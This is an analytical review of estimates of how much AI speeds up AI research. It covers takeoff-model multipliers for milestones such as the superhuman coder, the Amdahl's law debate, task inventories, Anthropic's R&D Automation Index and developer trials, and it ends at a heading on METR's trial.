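Extra researchers are worth less partly because they duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of AI research, represents this "stepping on toes" by setting λ, the exponent on research effort in Charles Jones's growth equation, below 1.

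The difference is large for a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once. Suppose a group's pace rises with the square root of its size, as with the imaginary ten-person team. Agents equivalent to ten times the staff then provide a serial uplift of only 3.2. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, whereas a true tenfold serial uplift would make it 2.7 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, the agents would have to be equivalent to 28 times the staff.

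Compute has a similar limitation, because more chips let a company run more experiments at once but may not make any single experiment finish sooner. Greenblatt leaves this out because he thinks it makes little difference. It could matter more for full training runs, which can take months, because researchers may need the result of one before planning the next. Forethought suggests companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

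### How much progress comes from algorithms

Greenblatt's second step depends on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures how fast algorithms improve by putting many benchmarks on a common scale, to compare models that were never evaluated on the same ones, and combining the trend in capability with data on training compute. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

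An earlier estimate, covering 2012 to 2023 and mostly the first stage of training, put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reach a given level of capability with the least compute, even if larger models reached that level first. This is a reasonable measure of how quickly others can catch up, but part of the gain can come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which doesn't help the leading company.

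To turn these rates into shares, we can assume that the compute in frontier training runs triples every year, the rate Kwa gives for compute in general. If efficiency also triples, half of progress comes from algorithms, as *AI 2027* assumes. A sixfold gain raises the share to 62%, close to Greenblatt's two-thirds, and a sixtyfold gain raises it to 79%. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 7.4 when the share is 50%, 5.7 when it is 62% and 4.4 when it is 79%. The disagreement about the share therefore matters much less than the disagreement about the labor exponent, which moved the required uplift from 3.7 to 21.

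Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that algorithms account for a larger share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Studies such as the one by Ho and colleagues rely on estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high mainly for the newest models, the studies attribute to larger training runs some gains that came from better algorithms.

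Even if algorithms account for a large share of progress, researchers may have needed more chips to achieve it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by spending on compute. Compute and the length of task that AI agents can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

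Growing compute also makes it harder to work out the multiplier from a company's results. Kwa calculates that tripling experiment compute each year raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, algorithmic progress would be 5.1 times as fast as at the start. The AI R&D progress multiplier would be only 2, because the company would have had the extra compute even without AI.

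Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because each input limits how useful the other can be. Suppose uplift reaches 2.5 and the company raises its experiment compute by the same factor, on top of its usual growth. Algorithmic progress then goes 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress doubles. An observer who overlooked the extra compute would infer an uplift of 5.3, although the actual uplift was 2.5 and the multiplier was 1.65. Tadepalli applies this reasoning to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. He calculates that AI's share falls to less than half if Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to uplift.

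## The multipliers that takeoff models assign to capability milestones

Forecasters need multipliers for AI systems that don't exist yet, because faster AI research brings the next system sooner. In the takeoff forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four future systems and estimate a multiplier for each. "Takeoff" here means the period between an AI that can do all of a company's coding and one that far surpasses people at everything.

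### Four milestones

A superhuman coder can do all the coding in AI research, but people may still have to decide which experiments to run. Under the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.

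The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher depends on the spread of ability among a company's researchers. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the system's work is worth sixteen times the best researcher's. The definition of artificial superintelligence applies a similar standard to every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Unaided time to the next milestone (median) | Main basis for the multiplier |
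|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | Judgment about five separate effects |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | Small surveys, adjusted by judgment |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | One survey answer, extrapolated beyond human ability |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | Judgment |

The unaided times are for human researchers with a fixed number of chips, and they add up to more than a century. The multipliers shorten that to about thirteen months. For example, people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25 during that work, it takes about five months.

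### Why a superhuman coder gets a 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments (which includes interpreting the results) and carrying them out. A superhuman coder takes over the second part. They assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster, so the company waits mainly for its chips and for people to think. They then estimate how much more the company could learn from the same chips.

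The largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from concentrating compute on the most important project. If a company normally gives its best team 20% of its chips, giving the team all of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times faster.

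Smaller experiments and projects that need little compute contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2. AI agents could also waste less compute on bugs and failed runs, for another factor of 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments, which test several variables at once, contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. The last factor, 0.8 to 1, is a penalty because the agents are copies of one another and share the same blind spots.

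Together, these estimates give a multiplier of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it a guess. A superhuman coder would probably help somewhat with choosing experiments too, which is a reason for a higher number. But they got an implausibly high result when they used the same method for the next milestone.

The formulas in the previous two sections give lower figures. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, a hundredfold coding speedup gives her an uplift of 3.3 at σ = 0.5 and 10 at σ = 1. With Greenblatt's exponents for labor and compute, algorithmic progress is then 1.9 or 3.5 times as fast. A multiplier of 5 requires an uplift of about 19 and therefore a σ of about 1.25, well above the estimates of 0.25 to 0.5 from related fields. Faster coding would have to make up for shortages of both human thinking and compute.

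### Why a superhuman AI researcher gets a 25

For this milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended their list of effects. They added a factor of 2 to 8 for the amount of thought that AI could put into choosing experiments, and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for the quality of that thought. The total came to 417, which they rejected as too high.

A survey they cite had the same problem. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. When they instead estimated separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, the product of those effects averaged 14. People who estimate effects one at a time may count the same gain more than once. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 also comes from estimating effects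 one at a time, and no survey provides a check on it.

To get to 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two other calculations. One assumes that every researcher becomes 30 times faster with no additional chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their research to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. The formula in their footnote gives 26% instead, which would make the result nearly 8. The poll's 60% would have given 14, so their adjustment halved the result. The 40% figure implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labor, close to Greenblatt's 0.45 and 0.55.

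Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, a figure they reached by brainstorming, and by 2.5 because every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company where everyone matched the best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone matched the median. Real companies already have some top researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25, which counts half the gap on a logarithmic scale. After a penalty for the loss of diversity, the total was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

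The other calculation starts from the company employees' answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the question was about overall progress and they wanted only the part that comes from algorithms. They then multiplied by 2.5 for ability and got 24.

They were surprised that the two results were so close. However, both include the 2.5 from the same eight friends, so a mistake in that number would shift both results in the same direction. The calculation based on company employees also leaves out the penalty for lost diversity, which would have cut its result to about 12.

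The estimates for later milestones rely even more on extrapolation. The eight friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The same reasoning would have given a further factor of 18 for artificial superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

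Their simulation used a single value for each multiplier, despite ranges as wide as 8 to 139, and they list this as a limitation. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast had influenced the spacing of milestones in the scenario but otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

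### Between today's AI and the first milestone

Current AI systems fall somewhere between no help and a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had to estimate a multiplier for these systems in *Timelines Forecast*, a companion piece on when the superhuman coder might arrive. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and Lifland roughly agreed. For the superhuman coder, they used median multipliers of 5.5 (Jurkovic) and 8.5 (Lifland).

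They intended to connect these values by geometric interpolation of the gain, which is the multiplier minus 1. Each equal step toward the superhuman coder then multiplies the gain by the same factor:

M(x) = 1 + (M₀ − 1) × [(M₁ − 1) / (M₀ − 1)]^x

M₀ is today's multiplier, M₁ is the superhuman coder's, and x is the fraction of the way there, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Suppose M₀ is 1.1 and M₁ is 8.5. The gain, which is the multiplier minus 1, then has to grow from 0.1 to 7.5, a factor of 75. Halfway there (x = 0.5), it has grown by a factor of √75, about 8.7, to 0.87, so the multiplier is 1.87. If M₁ is 5 instead, the multiplier halfway is 1.63.

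In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that a bug had made their simulation interpolate the multiplier itself instead of the gain.

| Progress toward a superhuman coder | Intended multiplier | Multiplier with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. The intended curve is also an assumption, since nobody had measured how the multiplier changes as AI approaches full automation of coding. Two people who agree on the multipliers for present tools and for a superhuman coder can still disagree on the multipliers for the systems in between.

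### The objection from Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, objected to the large multipliers. Under Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 25 is possible only if AI speeds up all but at most 96 minutes of the work in a forty-hour week, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if it speeds up all but 72 seconds. Newman argues that AI development includes much more than running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. He adds that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

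Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection with their example of an AI that can't code but chooses excellent experiments. Newman replied that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, while real research has many, and strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. He also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it becomes good at carrying them out, too late to relieve the earlier bottlenecks.

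The debate was about what the milestones include. Greenblatt, who is not an *AI 2027* author, pointed out that an AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant ability is good enough. An AI that outperforms people at everything except designing evaluations is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, so the multiplier of 25 doesn't apply to it. One *AI 2027* author agreed with Greenblatt's reasons and maintained that the forecast takes bottlenecks into account, though with a lot of uncertainty.

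Lifland added that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at these companies do to make AI better at AI research. He would probably leave out other people's work, mainly data collection. He also expects AI's abilities to develop more evenly than Newman does. A coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results that a computer can check, so an AI that learns to complete one has probably learned to handle vaguer research tasks too.

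In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman agreed that he had misread the milestones. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each one, but said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. He still found the highest multipliers hard to accept, and wasn't sure how quickly AI was improving at messy tasks or whether such speedups were possible with nearly fixed supplies of chips, real-world data and human experts.

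One commenter asked Newman to imagine a company with only 300 researchers, all of median ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same compute, so a company with the opposite traits should be able to pull far ahead. Newman found this helpful but said it didn't address his main worry, about activities other than thinking, coding and analyzing data.

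Greenblatt's reply works for the superhuman AI researcher, because the definition rules out human bottlenecks. It doesn't support the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder in the same way, because that system takes over only engineering. If people's other work takes up more than a fifth of the research process and gets no faster, Amdahl's law keeps the multiplier below 5. Human bottlenecks limit systems that automate only part of the coding even more.

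### Letting the multiplier follow from the tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. The user chooses how much effective compute it takes to automate 20% of the tasks and how much more it takes to automate all of them. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the rest.

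If AI did its tasks instantly and research needed every task in fixed proportions, the gain would follow Amdahl's law, so automating half the work would double the staff's productivity. Davidson's model also accounts for the compute that AI workers and experiments use. The resulting research effort improves software, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks.

This gives a multiplier for every stage of partial automation without a separate guess for each milestone, but it requires guesses about how much effective compute automation needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that Davidson gives too little weight to new abilities. He estimates software progress mainly from how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old result, then doubles the estimate to allow for better results from the same compute. They think doubling is not enough, because some older methods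 might never reach the new results no matter how much compute they had.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which replaced the forecasts published with *AI 2027*, takes a similar approach to coding but also models research taste separately. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is less demanding than the superhuman coder, which must also be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces.

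The model calculates research effort in three steps:

1. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model divides people and AI agents among the tasks as productively as possible, with σ = 1/3 between tasks. It then takes the square root of the total, because ten times as many coders are worth less than coders who are ten times as fast.
2. Coding labor combines with experiment compute to determine how much experimental work the company gets done. Here σ is about 0.87, so a shortage of chips limits the benefit of faster coding.
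3. The model multiplies the amount of experimental work by the company's average research taste. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses, so the average rises slowly at first and faster once AI passes most of the staff.

The multiplier is research effort with AI divided by research effort without it. Suppose unlimited coding labor would let a company do 20 times as much experimental work. If AI then made coding 32 times faster, the company would do about 3 times as much experimental work. If AI also raised average research taste by half, the multiplier would be about 4.4.

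The multiplier depends heavily on the assumed limit of 20, which is how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research. The 90% range for that limit was 2 to 201. With the rest of the formula unchanged, coding 32 times faster gives a multiplier of 1.3 if the limit is 2 and 5.5 if it is 201. Calculating the multiplier from tasks makes the assumptions easier to see but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

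Only some of the model's inputs rest on data. Its original date for the automated coder came from measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves was based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills. Many of the remaining values were intuitive guesses.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids some of these guesses by treating coding and research taste as a single skill. As a result, it forecasts only when AI could take over the research, not how fast progress would be afterward. If superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than this model predicts.

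### The 2026 revisions

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters no longer relied only on task length, because it was unclear what length would correspond to full automation of coding. They now preferred to extrapolate the coding speedup.

In the simple version, the gain from AI (the coding speedup minus 1) doubles at regular intervals, as in the intended interpolation. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speedup from an automated coder at 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 then takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The full model gives a speedup of 32 for an automated coder, which would take about 25 months to reach at the same doubling time.

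The doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic employees reported speedups of 1.25x with one model and, seven months later, 4x with another. After correcting for the second model being ahead of the trend, the forecasters got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling time was longer. At 3.5 months, the automated coder would arrive in about 15 months instead of 21.

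The forecasters also extrapolated AI company revenue, and found that revenue, task length and coding speedup all gave similar dates. AI Futures Project considers this agreement somewhat encouraging, but concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup model before he chose his values for it.

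Another change corrected how the model used past progress. Earlier versions assumed that people would achieve the current pace of AI research without AI's help. Once AI helps noticeably, that assumption credits people with some of AI's contribution, which the model then counts a second time. This made the forecast dates too early.

Early results from a research taste evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 and to expect AI's taste to improve faster. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers.

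*TasteVal* (2026) shows how a test can separate taste from coding. The AI under evaluation proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent implements the experiments for every model. If human experts need 20 hours of GPU time to reach a certain score and the AI needs 10, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2. A measurement like this could replace some of the guesswork about taste in the AI Futures Model. It would still leave out the skill of deciding which problems are worth working on, because a benchmark supplies the research problem.

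## Inventories of AI research tasks and how much of each is automated

Task-based models of the multiplier require an estimate of how much of AI research is already automated. One way to get it is to take an inventory, in which researchers list every task people do to build a better model, rate how much of each one AI has automated, and combine the ratings into a weighted average for the whole.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, an early inventory of AI research tasks. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than high-level planning and interpreting results. Opinions were mixed on detailed planning and on making code run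 efficiently at large scale.

All eight expected automation over the next five years to center on implementation, but they disagreed about how much it would help. Two thought that by 2029 AI agents would turn plain-language descriptions into finished code and experiments, which could automate half or more of their current work. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

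### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer and information research scientists lists only fifteen tasks, and the first, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, based on earlier research and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

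The "run" category covers keeping large clusters of chips working, keeping models available to users, and monitoring training and evaluation runs. Monitoring includes catching problems as they emerge and getting a run back on track. Owen's interviewees described it as checking logs, spotting faults in the cluster and fixing errors. They found it repetitive and time-consuming, which makes it attractive to automate, but it may also need high reliability.

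Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an imaginary engineer responsible for a training run.

| Rating | AI's role | What monitoring a run might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The engineer watches the charts herself |
| 1 | Marginal | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists | AI summarizes the logs, and she checks the summary and finds the fault |
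| 3 | Collaborates | She has AI trace a fault and write a repair, then decides what to do next |
| 4 | Leads | She asks AI to keep the run healthy, and approves its repairs |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI repairs the run overnight with little or no human involvement |

The higher ratings depend on reliability as well as skill. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks. But an engineer who can't tell which checks the agents failed still has to watch the run.

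The ratings are ordered, but the steps between them aren't equal. Moving from 0 to 1 saves the engineer a few searches, while moving from 4 to 5 could let her sleep through the night. An average rating of 3 across the list therefore doesn't correspond to a particular amount of time saved. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies could improve on them with internal benchmarks, surveys of researchers, or records of what people use AI for.

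### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic adopted the scale three months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three kinds of measurement: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first is the R&D Automation Index.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organized them into a tree of 542 nodes that branches from broad activities into narrower ones. The 378 most detailed nodes average about 40 sampled tasks each. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

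In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, so roughly two-thirds was at exactly that level. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months counts only work that moved from AI collaborating to AI leading. Suppose a task took an engineer ten hours by hand, four hours in February with AI collaborating, and three hours in August with AI leading. If all the work that Claude came to lead had changed in this way, the led share would have risen by about 26 percentage points, but the time people saved would have grown by only about 2.6% of the original hours. If the engineer's four hours had instead fallen to half an hour, the index would have risen by the same amount, but people would have saved 3.5 times as much additional time.

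### What OpenAI's agents write and what its researchers do

OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that its agents produced. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share. This fits the view of Owen's interviewees that planning is harder to automate, but a task's share of tokens is a poor measure of its importance. A one-page plan can determine a month of coding, which will produce many more tokens than the plan.

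Tokens also measure only the agents' side of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up account of its research inputs that covers both where researchers spend their time and how much they use agents. If agents produce a lot of text on a task and people spend few hours on it, people have probably handed most of it over. If agents produce little text and people spend more and more hours on the task, it is probably becoming a bottleneck. OpenAI has seen such bottlenecks form, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

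### From a share to a speedup

The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, but the speedup also depends on how much time people still spend on that work. Suppose a project used to take a team 100 hours, and AI now leads work that took 26 of those hours. If people still spend a tenth of the old time giving instructions and approving results, that work takes 2.6 hours and the whole project takes 76.6, so the team is 1.31 times as fast. If supervision and corrections take half the old time, the project takes 87 hours and the team is only 1.15 times as fast.

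This leaves out the work AI collaborates on, which is a much larger share. The next table includes it, using invented figures for all the time savings, and assumes that AI saves no time on the remaining tenth.

| Level of automation | Hours before AI | Hours now if AI needs little help | Hours now if AI needs a lot of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads | 26 | 2.6 | 13 |
| AI collaborates | 64 | 32 | 51.2 |
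| Below collaboration | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 44.6 | 74.2 |
| Speedup | – | 2.24x | 1.35x |

If AI needs little help, the collaborative work saves 32 hours and the led work saves 23.4, so the headline figure of 26% covers less than half of the gain. With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged compute, the two speedups would make algorithmic progress 1.56 and 1.18 times as fast, so the same ratings are compatible with very different multipliers.

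They are harder to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that researchers at a company whose overall progress has doubled must be working at least four times as fast. To reach a speedup of 4, the team would have to finish in 25 hours. The led work would take 2.6 hours and the unassisted work 10, leaving 12.4 hours for collaborative work that used to take 64. People would have to do that collaborative work in a fifth of the old time while still making the decisions and fitting the pieces together.

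Cotra thinks a speedup of 10 might be necessary after several months of faster progress. That would be impossible in this example, because the unassisted tenth of the work would take all the available time. The real speedup could be higher than the example allows, because AI may save time on the lowest-rated tasks too, and researchers can shift toward work that AI does well. Claude may also have improved between August and November, when Cotra made her estimate.

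### Hours, tokens, cost or value

So far, the 26% has been a share of the hours the work took before AI. Those hours are the right weight for this calculation, but they are hard to measure once nobody works without AI. Other weights are easier to collect but can give very different answers. The table below shows what a led share of 26% would mean under six of these other weights, using invented relationships between each weight and the pre-AI hours and assuming that AI doesn't speed up any other work.

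| What the 26% is a share of | Link to hours before AI | Speedup if a tenth of human time remains | Speedup if half remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours before AI | The same 26% | 1.31x | 1.15x |
| People's hours now | Depends on how much time AI saved | 3.34x | 1.26x |
| Entries in a task list | Led tasks are half as long as average, so 13% | 1.13x | 1.07x |
| Agents' tokens | Led tasks use many tokens, so 10% | 1.10x | 1.05x |
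| Spending on staff and compute | Led tasks use a lot of compute, so 15% | 1.16x | 1.08x |
| Value of the research | Led tasks are brief but important, so 5% | 1.05x | 1.03x |

The largest estimate comes from counting the hours people now spend on each task. If they spend 26 of every 100 hours on work that takes a tenth of its old time, that work would have taken 260 hours by hand. With the other 74 hours included, the same output would once have taken 334 hours, or 3.34 times as long. This ratio is the current work acceleration, and it can overstate the gain.

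The row for value shows the opposite problem, because choosing a research direction may take 5% of the hours but account for far more of a project's success. An AI that took over this choice would save little time, but a better choice could matter more than all the hours saved elsewhere, and a worse one could waste those hours. One of Owen's interviewees warned in 2024 that automation's overall effect might be much greater or smaller than the number of work hours suggests.

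### Ratings by the model under study

Claude supplies the ratings in the R&D Automation Index, so the index depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution. A second Claude model makes the final judgment, which should catch some careless mistakes, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The records may also favor the agents, because they include each step of an agent's work but may include only a short instruction from an engineer who solved a problem on a walk or in a conversation. A rater who reads only the records could easily conclude that the agent led the work.

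Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether an AI led a task or collaborated on it, because that depends on who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from users in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The same model could therefore lead a task for an expert but only collaborate on it with a beginner. If a company hired many new researchers, its index might fall even though its AI hadn't changed.

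A company could check the model's ratings by asking the people who did a sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing the model's answers, then publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who will monitor measurements such as this one. Outsiders who rate tasks without access to a company, as Epoch AI did for its first list, have no stake in the result but have to guess how people there work.

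### Tasks that disappear and tasks that AI creates

An inventory describes research work at one moment, but automation changes that work. For example, Epoch AI notes that human researchers need memos summarizing the main lessons of an experiment, but AI systems might share what they learn in some other way. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and six of those 26 become unnecessary. The share AI leads falls from 26% to 21%, although people still have the same 74 tasks.

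New tasks can raise the share of tasks that AI leads. Anthropic (2025) found that its engineers were using AI for work they had previously neglected, and *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of that research, reports that 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. If AI leads 20 of a team's 100 old tasks and then also leads 20 new ones, its share rises from 20% to 33%, even though it still leads only 20% of the old tasks. The new tasks may also add little value.

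AI also creates work for people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe "meta-work", in which employees build tools to see what their agents are doing and monitor their progress. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A task list from 2024 would miss most of this work and so understate the share of work people still do.

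A fixed list of the tasks people did before AI shows how much of the old work AI has taken over, but it becomes less relevant every year. An updated list describes the company's current work, but the automated share can then change because the list changed as well as because AI took over more tasks. Anthropic's list comes from July 2026, when staff already used agents heavily, so it may leave out tasks that had disappeared by then. Publishing the automated share for both kinds of list would let readers separate the two effects. Neither share would be much use if AI eventually made progress by methods unlike human research, a possibility that Epoch AI also raises.

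### Is research judgment one task or many?

How finely an inventory divides research judgment can change the share of tasks AI leads as much as an improvement in AI can. If AI leads five of 20 equally weighted tasks, and judgment is one of the other 15, AI's share is 25%. Splitting judgment into six tasks makes a list of 25 equally weighted tasks without changing the work itself. AI's share then falls to 20% if it leads none of the six, or rises to 32% if it leads three.

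Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divides judgment especially finely because people disagree about it, with separate entries for decisions such as whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training. Owen's interviews support some division, because the researchers considered setting a research direction hard to automate but were less sure about planning individual experiments, since an advisor can already hand a project idea to someone else to carry out.

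Forecasting models usually need a single number for research judgment. The AI Futures Model gives each AI system one level of research taste, and METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from coding. This makes sense if the various kinds of judgment improve together, but otherwise a test of one kind may be a poor measure of the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score on a test of choosing the next step in a research project rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much narrower task than deciding which project deserves a year of work and a large share of the company's chips.

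Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is skeptical of predictions of an intelligence explosion, doubts that any list of tasks, however detailed, can capture judgment. In a September 2026 reply to Anthropic's index, he argued that people can hand anything to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. People are then left with the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. On this view, AI could lead every item on a list while people still limited the pace of research. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

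The precedent is weaker evidence about AI research, where unreleased code can be useful. But it shows that a company can automate nearly all of a visible activity and gain much less than one would expect from the share automated. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes disagreement over AI's growing role in research. Some people see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of software tools.

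Whether Narayanan is right depends partly on how much time the interstitial work takes and whether it shrinks as AI improves. A task inventory alone can't show this, because it leaves out work that nobody has managed to describe. Owen suggested recording in detail how researchers spend their time and linking those records to the bottlenecks the researchers report. If the records covered whole working days, the hours that fit no category would roughly measure what the inventory had missed.

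## Controlled trials of developers with and without AI

Unlike task inventories, randomized controlled trials directly measure how much time AI saves. Researchers decide at random whether a developer may use AI for a task, then compare how long tasks take with and without it.

Early trials tested code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a developer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and reports that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks.

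### METR's early-2025 trial

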